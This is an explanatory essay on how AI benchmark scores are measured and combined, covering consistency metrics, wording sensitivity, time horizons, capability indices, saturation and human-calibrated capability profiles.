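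Questions in later versions may be selected even more heavily for being ones that models get wrong. Google is running a contest until 15 December, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models get wrong. Submissions that expose new weaknesses should make the exam more useful for tracking progress, but a lower score on a new version wouldn't mean models had become less reliable.

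### Were people just as consistent?

Human raters also checked the exam. Faisal reports that on every seed, at least three of four raters answered correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If that average covers the same raters and seeds, all four were right on about 63% of the seeds, and exactly one was wrong on the rest.

The top five models, at 96% to 98%, did better on single attempts than the raters did. The comparison is rough because the raters' figure covers only the seeds, while the models' figures also cover the variations, and because requiring three correct raters per seed raised the human average. But it doesn't support the idea that the best models are worse than people at these tasks overall.

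Faisal gives no human score on the 16-answer test, and the 90.8% isn't enough to work it out. People would pass about 21% of families if they had the same 90.8% chance on every answer, but 91% if they always got some families right and always got the others wrong. The models' average of 85.8% could be far above the human score or slightly below it. Comparing it with an assumed human score of 100% would repeat the mistake of treating people as perfect at routine tasks.

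Testing people's consistency is harder than testing a model's. A model can start each attempt with no memory of the last one, but a person who miscounts some blocks will probably remember the answer and give it again. Evaluators could leave several days between attempts, or give people only the four variations. Either way, they would have to score the models under the same rule.

### Changing the wording

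Repeating an identical prompt doesn't test whether a model is consistent when people phrase the same request differently. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures this with "accessibility", the share of equivalent wordings of a question that a model answers correctly. For example, "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" are equivalent wordings. A model's accessibility profile is the distribution of these shares across a benchmark's questions.

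They used six benchmarks covering facts, mathematics, general knowledge and tool use. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the questions, and other models checked that the meaning was unchanged. Each question had at least five wordings, typically seven to ten. Between 18 and 21 models, including some from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and GPT families, took each benchmark without extended reasoning.

Faghih and colleagues call a question "brittle" for a model if the model gets some wordings right and others wrong. For the median model, 55% of questions were brittle on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 37% on MMLU, a test of academic subjects. The share was 20% to 24% on two mathematics benchmarks and a tool-use benchmark. It was only 6% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, because models got most of those questions wrong however they were phrased.

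Some of this brittleness may come from bad rewrites. Human annotators disagreed with the automated check on 2% to 3% of the pairs they examined. If 2.5% of the accepted rewrites changed the meaning, a question with eight rewrites would have an 18% chance of including at least one bad one. Not every bad rewrite would change a model's score, so 18% is closer to an upper limit on the share of questions affected. Bad rewrites also affect comparisons between models less, because every model saw the same wordings.

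Random variation between attempts could also look like sensitivity to wording. To check, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness in 6.6% of comparisons within a wording and 17.2% of comparisons between wordings.

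Using five wordings instead of five attempts at one wording raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Measuring pass^k with a single wording therefore tends to overstate how dependable a model is for people who phrase things their own way, and measuring pass@k with a single wording understates what they could get by rephrasing.

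Whether a model must succeed every time or only once can also change which model looks better. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, the two rules ranked the models in opposite orders for 53%. Most of these reversals were small, and each model led by more than two points under one of the rules in only 11 pairs. In one of the larger reversals, GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead of Qwen-3 1.7B when a model had to succeed on all five wordings of a tool-use request, but 6.8 points behind when one success was enough.

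Reasoning made some models less consistent on MMLU. Turning it on in six sizes of Qwen3 lowered average accuracy by three points, but reduced the share of questions answered correctly under every wording by 10.9 points. On GSM8K, a grade-school maths test, that share rose by more than accuracy did in all six sizes.

These models are mostly small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to frontier models. The method is practical for newer models, though, because testing two wordings on half of the questions takes the same compute as testing one wording on all of them. On five of the six benchmarks, it also estimated average performance about as precisely.

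### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Time horizons also depend on the required success rate. Using its original set of tasks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success, but only 27 minutes for 80%. The 50% horizon is almost 11 times as long, although both figures come from one curve fitted to the same results.

The ratio between a model's 50% and 80% horizons depends on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The odds of failure are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 1 to 4 at the 80% horizon. Opus 4.5's two horizons are about 3.4 doublings apart, so its odds of failure rose by a factor of about 1.5 with each doubling of task length. With METR's average factor of 1.82, a model with the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 58 minutes. Two models with equal 50% horizons can therefore have 80% horizons that differ by a factor of two.

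Requiring a higher success rate would give much shorter horizons. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to 95% success gives a horizon of about two minutes. Such estimates are unreliable because a few faulty tasks could keep any model below 95%, and the curve may be inaccurate that far from its middle.

The 80% in an 80% horizon is an average success rate over tasks of the same length. A model may always pass some of those tasks and always fail others, as GPT-5 did, so the figure doesn't mean that it succeeds on four of every five attempts at a particular task. Someone who wants to hand a model one specific job learns more from a few trial runs of that job than from either horizon.

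### Choosing a measure

Faghih and colleagues recommend counting a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, when it is easy to detect failures and try again. A mathematician whose proof checker rejects every bad proof can ignore a model's failed attempts, apart from their cost. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, the mathematician will pay for ten attempts on average.

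When a wrong answer may go unnoticed, a model should be judged by whether every attempt succeeds. Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most multi-step tasks. At 97% accuracy per step, more than half of 23-step tasks would fail if the steps were independent and the model could not recover from errors. In practice, errors tend to be concentrated in the model's weak spots, so a task that avoids them could run for much longer, and one that repeatedly hits them would fail sooner.

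Scoring tasks by different rules can make a smooth profile look jagged. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on every question in both mathematics and clock-reading, and people average 70% on both tests with a standard deviation of 15 points. The model's z-score is 0.67 on each, and its jaggedness index is 0. If its developer reports pass@4 for mathematics, that score rises to 99.8%, and if a critic reports pass^4 for clock-reading, that score falls to 41%. The z-scores are then 1.99 and −1.94, and the index is 1.96.

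Time horizons can mislead in the same way. Comparing Opus 4.5's 50% horizon in one domain with its 80% horizon in another would suggest an elevenfold difference even if it performed identically in both.

Announcements about research mathematics usually count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, while *Humanity's First Exam* penalises every failure. When both are scored by the same rule, Astra does much better on the exam than on the 68 open Erdős problems. GPT-6 Astra solved five of the Erdős problems at least once and two on every attempt, while the later GPT-6.2 Astra solved 100% of the exam's families at least once and 92.4% every time. The contrast looks jagged only by human standards, since hardly anyone could solve even one of the Erdős problems. Evaluators would need to give people the same 16-answer test to tell whether 92.4% is a weakness by those standards.

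## What do averages and saturated benchmarks hide?

Even when evaluators score every task by the same rule, combining the scores into one number can hide how much a system's performance varies between tasks. Suppose system A gets 70% of questions right in both programming and chart-reading, while system B gets 95% right in programming and 45% in chart-reading. Both average 70%, although B gets most chart-reading questions wrong. Slightly changing the weight given to each subject could put either system ahead.

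| How the scores are combined | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 70% | 70% |
| Programming counts for 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Chart-reading counts for 60% | 70% | 65% |
| A second programming test, with the same results | 70% | 78% |
| A second chart-reading test, with the same results | 70% | 62% |

System A's equal percentages don't make it smooth by human standards, since people may find one test much easier than the other.

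### Two popular indices

Epoch AI's *Overview* of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) describes a single scale of general capability built from 41 benchmarks. A plain average wouldn't work, because most models take only some of the benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses a method similar to item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability C, taking a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α, has an expected score of:

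expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must therefore gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

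Each model has only one C, and expected scores always rise with C, so a model with a higher ECI should do better on every benchmark. The formula can't represent B beating A at programming and losing to it on charts. If the two tests had the same difficulty and slope, B's expected score would be the same on both, and its 95% and 45% would count as noise.

Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. These indices reveal some of the unevenness that the general ECI hides, but only relative to other AI models, so a weakness that a model shares with its peers, such as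 reading clocks badly, would not show up as unevenness.

Version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each count for 25%. Tests that involve tools carry 70% of the weight. A model that scored 95% on those tests and 45% on the rest would average 80%, while a model with the two scores swapped would average 60%. The index is mostly text in English, and Artificial Analysis tests image inputs separately, so being unable to read a clock in an image doesn't lower a model's index score.

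The tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index also change between versions. Version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench and added tests closer to paid work, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that the top score was about 50, compared with 73 on the previous version. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps. These revisions help the index separate new models, but scores from different versions aren't comparable.

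### The general factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 between people's scores on a wide range of tests. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores.

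AI benchmarks are even more closely correlated. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between those in different categories. Several researchers have estimated how much of the variation in scores one factor explains. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used models released from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used benchmarks created since 2023 and estimated missing scores from similar models.

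| Analysis | AI models | Tests | Variation explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer, all complete data | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same, with the trend over time removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 4 | 64% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |

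The highest figures partly reflect progress over time. Early models are worse than later ones at nearly everything, so including both raises all the correlations. Krakauer suggests that the drop to 64% reflects specialisation among reasoning models, but admits that four models are too few to confirm it. With so few, even random scores would often produce a main factor that explains more than half the variation.

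Further factors are harder to establish. After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that MATH, a set of competition problems, correlated positively with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K with the coding test HumanEval. He calls these groups reasoning and execution. Most of the other correlations became negative, which he takes as evidence of a trade-off between the groups. But removing the general factor makes negative correlations almost inevitable. All five tests count almost equally towards it, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and the remaining correlations must average about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer reports.

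Epoch AI's second factor was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI sees this as slight evidence that developers have to work on each ability separately. If that is right, the general factor exists largely because developers work on many abilities at once, and abilities that nobody works on could stay weak.

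The choice of tests also affects how many factors an analysis finds. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with the three that Burnell and colleagues found in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). It warns that AI may need a different range of tests than people do.

### Separating ability from size

Model size could also create a general factor, because larger models tend to do better on most tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined this using OpenLLM Leaderboard scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. Controlling for the number of parameters reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the pattern.

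Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities" analysis, in which model size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores, which also contain measurement error. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variation shared across tasks. In the structured analysis, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

But Kearns's structured analysis both took size into account and replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. With the curve alone, the three factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have split the dominant factor. The structured method predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than an existing method, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

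In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and warned that aggregate scores also contain substantial measurement noise.

### Gaps that all models share

A strong general factor doesn't make models even by human standards. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Mathematics | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 30% |
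| Model 2 | 80% | 40% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 50% |
| Median person | 40% | 90% |

The three models' scores correlate perfectly, and one factor explains all the variation between them. Yet every model is better than the median person at mathematics and worse at reading clocks. Correlations depend only on how the models differ from one another, so taking 20 points off every model's clock score would not change the correlations. A test on which every model scored zero would have no variation to analyse.

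The gaps appear when the analysis includes people. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) adds nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts, to an index like Epoch AI's. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score close to chance on GPQA-type questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The single-scale version left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, removing the tests on which models look weakest.

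A version with four scales kept all the benchmarks. The leading models were above every human group in scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles, they were below the expert groups but probably above average people. The puzzle result is uncertain because the data covered only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. The researchers had to assume, among other things, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of their ten runs reached a different solution, in which the best models were below average people on puzzles.

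### When a test runs out of room

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Under the ECI formula, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty matches its capability. If the benchmark has ARC-AGI's slope, ten more ECI points raise the score to 89%, the next ten to 98.5%, and the next ten to 99.8%. The last ten ECI points add only 1.3 percentage points to the score.

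Designers can delay saturation by varying the difficulty of the questions, but *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that this leaves fewer questions at each level and makes the results noisier. Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

Saturation can also make a model look less jagged over time. Suppose a mathematics test and a clock-reading test have the same slope. A model's mathematical ability is 20 ECI points above the difficulty of the first test, and its clock-reading ability equals the difficulty of the second. It scores 98.5% in mathematics and 50% in clock reading. If both abilities improve by ten points, the scores rise to 99.8% and 89%. The gap between the scores falls from 49 points to 11, although the gap between the abilities is still 20.

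GPQA Diamond is a 2026 example of a saturated benchmark. In the data for *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, the best model scored 94.6%, compared with 81.2% for experts, and Artificial Analysis now lists the test as a legacy evaluation. The paper interprets such results as reflecting breadth of recall more than the ability to do research. Similarly, in mathematics, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but resolved none of the 68 open Erdős problems.

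### Do benchmark points have equal units?

Benchmark points aren't a common unit for comparing a model's strengths in different areas. Going from 40% to 60% might take a small improvement on one test and a breakthrough on another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that scores can usually rank models but can't show how far apart they are. Someone who gets six out of ten maths questions right isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four.

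The essay applies the same argument to more sophisticated scales. The distances between models on the ECI depend on assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. Other curves can fit the data just as well and would give different distances. Kearns's results show that such choices can matter, since replacing a straight line with a curve turned one dominant factor into two large ones.

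Time horizons have a natural unit, but how large an advance looks still depends on the scale. The essay gives 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that update would be a bigger advance than everything before it combined, but on a logarithmic scale it is a little over one doubling.

The human standard deviations in the jaggedness index have a similar limitation. They show how unusual a score is among people, but one standard deviation in mathematics may not represent the same amount of ability as one in reading clocks.

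There is still a good case for these indices, because many uses don't require equal units. Someone comparing models tested on different benchmarks mainly wants to know which is better overall, and Epoch AI finds that a single number predicts benchmark scores very well. The essay concedes that changing the curve would leave the broad picture much the same, since ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order.

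Epoch AI makes the stronger claim that the scale is linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. Benchmark scores alone can't establish this. A single index is also less suitable for studying jaggedness, because combining the scores removes information about where a model is strong or weak. Reversals between models and people are better evidence of jaggedness, and some researchers instead build scales from what tasks demand.

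### When work differs from the benchmark

An average can also mislead an organisation whose work has a different mix of tasks from the benchmark. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows that a system does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when the organisation's most frequent tasks are those the system handles worst. In terms of error rates:

error at work − error on the benchmark = Σ (w_i − b_i) × e_i

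Here e_i is the system's error rate on task type i, w_i is that type's share of the organisation's work, and b_i is its share of the benchmark.

Suppose 80% of an insurer's tasks involve reading charts and 20% involve programming. System B's error rate is 30% on the equally weighted benchmark but 45% at the insurer. At a software company with the opposite mix, it is 15%. System A's error rate is 30% everywhere, so the insurer should choose A and the software company should choose B, even though the two systems have the same benchmark average.

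The benchmark can also understate how much an improvement helps. Raising B's chart-reading accuracy from 45% to 55% adds five points to its benchmark average but eight points to its success rate at the insurer. Gans argues that organisations with better information about their own work would put more effort into targeted fixes like this.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans describes another way an average can understate the risk. If a bridge's supports are alternately two and eight metres apart, the average gap is five metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans, so the average gap they experience is 6.8 metres. If the gaps represent holes in a model's knowledge, users will encounter the large ones more often than a simple count suggests. Adding supports until the gaps are one and four metres makes the bridge safer, but people still spend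 80% of the distance on the longer spans.

These are theoretical results, so they don't show how often real workplaces have an unfavourable mix of tasks. An organisation could also do better than the benchmark by giving the system only the tasks it handles well.

Gans recommends that providers report performance by task category, so that each organisation can apply its own weights. The categories would need to be fairly narrow. A score of 45% on charts could mean 45% on every kind of chart, or 90% on bar charts and zero on dials, and a company that mostly reads dials would need to know which.

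## What do profiles look like when several corrections are made together?

Getting an accurate score for each task category may require correcting for leaked questions, faulty answer keys and other artifacts together. Adding up the separate corrections can give the wrong result, because some raise a score, others lower it, and several can affect the same questions.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model would get 60% of them right if they were all new and correctly marked. Twenty questions have wrong answer keys, twenty have leaked with their published answers, and ten of these have both problems. The model recites the published answer to every leaked question, so it gets credit even when that answer is wrong.

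| Questions removed | Questions left | Marked right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 62 | 62% |
| Faulty | 80 | 52 | 65% |
| Leaked | 80 | 42 | 52.5% |
| Faulty or leaked | 70 | 42 | 60% |

Removing the faulty questions raises the score by 3 points, and removing the leaked ones lowers it by 9.5. Applying both changes to the original 62% gives 55.5%, but removing both groups together gives the correct 60%. Most of the error comes from the ten questions that are both faulty and leaked, because adding the two corrections subtracts the credit for them twice. The overlap is realistic, since GPT-5.2 passed at least one faulty coding task by remembering a requirement that the task didn't state.

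Fixing one problem can also expose another. For example, when models got better descriptions of visual puzzles, they made fewer perception errors but more reasoning errors.

### Rating what each question demands

Evaluators can correct scores for several artifacts at once by rating every question for the things that might make it hard, then estimating the effects of those things together. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a set of rated questions called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

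ADeLe has 18 scales, which run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive capabilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two address measurement artifacts. "Atypicality" measures how unlikely a question is to have appeared before, which helps identify answers a model may have memorised. "Volume" measures how long the question would take a competent person, which distinguishes ten easy sums from one hard one. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

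GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions and three examples for each level. Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the levels the people agreed on.

A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of natural science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If the test contained many extra copies of the hardest questions, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level wouldn't change.

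Ability estimates are therefore much less sensitive than accuracy to the mix of easy and hard questions, but adversarial filtering can still distort them. If a designer kept only the level-5 questions that Llama failed, Llama's success rate at that level and its estimated ability would both fall. The estimates can also reflect memorised answers, because the rule about other demands removes unusually unfamiliar questions but keeps familiar ones.

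### One question, worked through

In the Sally–Anne test of false belief, Sally leaves her marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question is where Sally will look for the marble. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Suppose a model has an ability of 2 in understanding other minds and 5 in quantitative reasoning. It will probably fail a Sally–Anne question that requires a 4 in understanding other minds, and its quantitative ability won't help. If its ability to understand other minds rose to 5, it would probably succeed. But the Sally–Anne test is famous, so the question would presumably get a low rating for atypicality, and a model could also pass by remembering the answer.

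For each AI system, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict success from all 18 demands and the guessing rating. They measured how often the model gave a higher chance of success to a question the system got right than to one it got wrong. Random predictions would score 0.5 and perfect ones 1.

| Questions to predict | Score of the predictions | Average error in the predicted success rate |
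|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of each question also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new ones. The ratings evidently capture much of what makes a question hard for these systems, but they work less well on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models.

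The 15 systems tested are now old, and the strongest was OpenAI's o1. How much each system knew depended mostly on its size. Those trained to reason step by step did better at mathematics and logic, at picking out relevant information, and at understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested this last ability. A benchmark's name was often a poor guide to what it required. For example, a civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also drew considerably on most of the other abilities.

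### Adjusting the scales to people

An ADeLe profile can't show whether a model is jagged by human standards, because level 4 may be much rarer among people on one scale than on another. As a rule of thumb, each level was supposed to be about ten times rarer than the one below. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tested this against human results from five sources:

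- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for younger pupils
- ICAR, a free collection of reasoning tests taken mostly online
- UK Biobank, a large British health study that gave adults a two-minute reasoning test
- ReliabilityBench, the questions on anagrams, addition and other topics from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues' 2024 study.

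None of these groups represents the world's population, so Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate how that population would do. For example, 19% of the PISA students correctly calculated a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The researchers gave a language model the question, that percentage and a description of the students, then asked it to estimate what percentage of the world's population would succeed. They told the model to consider schooling, forgetting, age and health.

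Nobody knows the true worldwide percentage, so the researchers tested the method on an easier problem. They gave the language models results from one subgroup, such as women or a single country, and asked them to estimate the result for everyone who took the test. The last column shows the error from assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup.

| Test | Average error of five language models | Average error with no adjustment |
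|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 6.8 points |
| PISA | 8.7 to 11.2 points | Not given |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 12.9 points |

The adjustment clearly helped on ICAR. On TIMSS, three of the five language models did worse than making no adjustment, and the other two were less than a point better. The estimates had a correlation of about 0.59 with the real results in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but only about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt. Extrapolating to the world's population is harder still, because it includes people who have never been to school.

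With that caution, the results suggest that an extra level adds very different amounts of difficulty on different scales. Each extra level cut the share of people who would succeed by a factor of about 32 on the volume scale, 5 on the knowledge scales, and only 1.6 on the comprehension scales. On the fitted lines, about 66 times as many people could answer a level-4 comprehension question as a level-4 knowledge question. A model at level 4 on both would have a flat ADeLe profile, but far fewer people would match its knowledge than its comprehension.

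Romero and colleagues say that once the scales are comparable, current AI systems rank higher against people in knowledge than in other abilities. That is plausible, but their results calibrate the scales and don't include profiles of individual AI systems, so the size of the difference is unknown. Questions rated as demanding more understanding of other minds came out as easier for people, probably because there were too few of them. The method therefore can't yet show how models compare with people on social reasoning.

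All the questions were text-only, and a language model rated their demands. If language models overestimate how well people in poor countries would do on a school test, the adjusted scale will make an AI system's knowledge look less exceptional than it is.

### Eight capabilities in six systems

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) applied similar ratings to newer systems. The researchers tested three Google models and three OpenAI models, without tools, on 19,535 mostly text questions. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities. The researchers dropped two capabilities on which the two models' ratings didn't agree, then merged the other 16 into eight groups of capabilities that questions tended to require together.

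A question may require several capabilities, and the statistical model assumes that success depends most on the one where the system falls furthest short. The model estimates a level for each capability from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. The levels are on a logarithmic scale, so they can be negative. This table shows the six-system average and three individual profiles.

| Capability | Raw accuracy, six systems | Level, six systems | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
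|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 59.0% | 5.59 | 6.25 | 6.17 | 2.95 |
| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.08 | 4.79 | 2.59 | 4.32 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 | 5.03 | 2.22 | 4.07 |
| Combining and controlling information | 58.8% | 3.70 | 4.90 | 4.19 | 2.91 |
| Episodic memory (events) | 56.0% | 3.23 | 2.67 | 4.51 | 3.06 |
| Action planning | 57.3% | 1.99 | 4.25 | 1.34 | 2.31 |
| Instrumental reasoning (using objects and actions to reach a goal) | 56.8% | 1.22 | 1.44 | 1.30 | −0.51 |
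| Object permanence (tracking things out of sight) | 45.8% | 0.29 | 0.27 | −0.34 | 1.58 |

On average, the systems were strongest at semantic memory, social cognition and language, and weakest at action planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence. Prunty and colleagues call the shapes of the six profiles "remarkably similar", but the similarity varies between pairs. The correlation is 0.94 between the two Gemini 3 models but only about 0.42 between GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro also differs from the average pattern, because it is stronger at action planning than at episodic memory.

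Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8% overall, below the older GPT-4o-mini at 48.7%. This is surprising, so the testing setup may have lowered Gemini's score. If it did, Gemini's unusual profile is partly an artifact.

The largest differences within a profile are much bigger than the reported uncertainty. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the 95% interval is roughly 5.5 to 7.0 for semantic memory and 0.0 to 0.5 for object permanence. The intervals for language and action planning overlap, so their order is less certain. The three capabilities with the lowest averages are the hardest to separate statistically, because raising one estimate can require lowering another.

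These intervals are probably too narrow, since they don't account for errors in the demand ratings or in the rule for combining capabilities. Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated systems with known profiles, and the estimates matched the true values well (average correlation 0.84). But they used the same rule to generate the simulated answers, so the test can't show whether real systems follow it.

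A more basic problem is that the levels aren't equivalent across capabilities. A level-4 demand on memory and a level-4 demand on social cognition are both high but may differ greatly in difficulty. The profile doesn't show that a system is better at social cognition than at object permanence by human standards, and there is no human mean or spread from which to calculate the jaggedness index.

The test format also limits what we can conclude from the weaknesses. A written story about a hidden object tests object permanence differently from a video. Prunty and colleagues point out that a deployed agent might have software that tracks hidden objects for it. None of the six systems is among the leading models of late 2026.

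### Tracing unevenness inside a small network

With large models, it is hard to tell whether a strange pattern of errors comes from the model or the test. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) avoids this problem by training small networks on an artificial game where the correct prediction is known for every input.

Each round of the game shows a board with four weights placed in five slots. Only the total weight in the first slot matters. A high total switches a hidden mode on, a low total switches it off, and a middle total leaves it unchanged. The network has to predict the probabilities of a low, middle or high total on the next board, which depend on the mode. It therefore has to add up the weights in the first slot and remember the mode from earlier rounds.

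The networks' average error was at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 bits for a predictor that ignored earlier rounds. But on some specially constructed sequences, the networks' probabilities were about as wrong as if they had inferred the opposite mode.

Tsiokos then trained simple classifiers to read the slot totals from the networks' internal states. The classifiers could read the first slot's total on 26% to 37% of boards before the networks were trained, and on 97% to 98% afterward. For the four slots that didn't matter, the figure fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. The networks had learned the arithmetic unevenly, in line with what the task rewarded.

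Errors also clustered where the first slot's total was close to a boundary between categories. In a later group of three networks, 433 of the 473 misclassified boards were near a boundary, although fewer than 4% of all boards are.

Other experiments changed how the networks received the totals. In one, three networks had learned to calculate the totals as a separate output but didn't use that output for their predictions. Connecting it cut the number of misclassified boards from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39. In another, networks that received the exact totals as input made fewer errors when each possible total had its own input unit (0, 0 and 2 misclassified boards) than when the totals came as ordinary numbers (317, 121 and 10).

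Further training could also undo what a network had learned. After a single update on prediction alone, a network that had calculated every total correctly was correct on only 13, 2 or 11 of 128 boards, depending on the run. Networks clearly failed on 42 sequences, and Tsiokos could not identify the cause for 19 of them.

This is good evidence that training can produce uneven competence even when the test has no faulty answers or unclear questions, but weak evidence about why large models are uneven. The networks had about 40,000 parameters and a different design from current language models, and each condition had only three runs. Nobody has tested people on the game, so the results show gaps in competence among similar inputs rather than jaggedness by human standards. Tsiokos calls the extension to larger systems "a test to run".

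### What each study corrects

The four studies correct for different things, and none covers every major artifact.

| Study | Controls for | Leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| ADeLe | The mix of easy and hard questions; partly for length, familiarity and guessing | Human comparison, visual tasks, faulty answer keys, errors in the demand ratings |
| Population calibration | Narrow human samples and unequal scales, as far as the language models' estimates are right | Leaked questions, visual tasks, errors in the demand ratings |
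| Eight capabilities | The mix of demands, and questions that require several capabilities | Human comparison, leaked questions, guessing, visual tasks, tools |
| Controlled network | Faulty answers, unclear questions and unknown task structure | Human comparison, and whether large models behave in the same way |

Combining the first three methods would cover more of the artifacts. But all three rely on language models to rate the questions, so a mistake in those ratings could carry through every stage.

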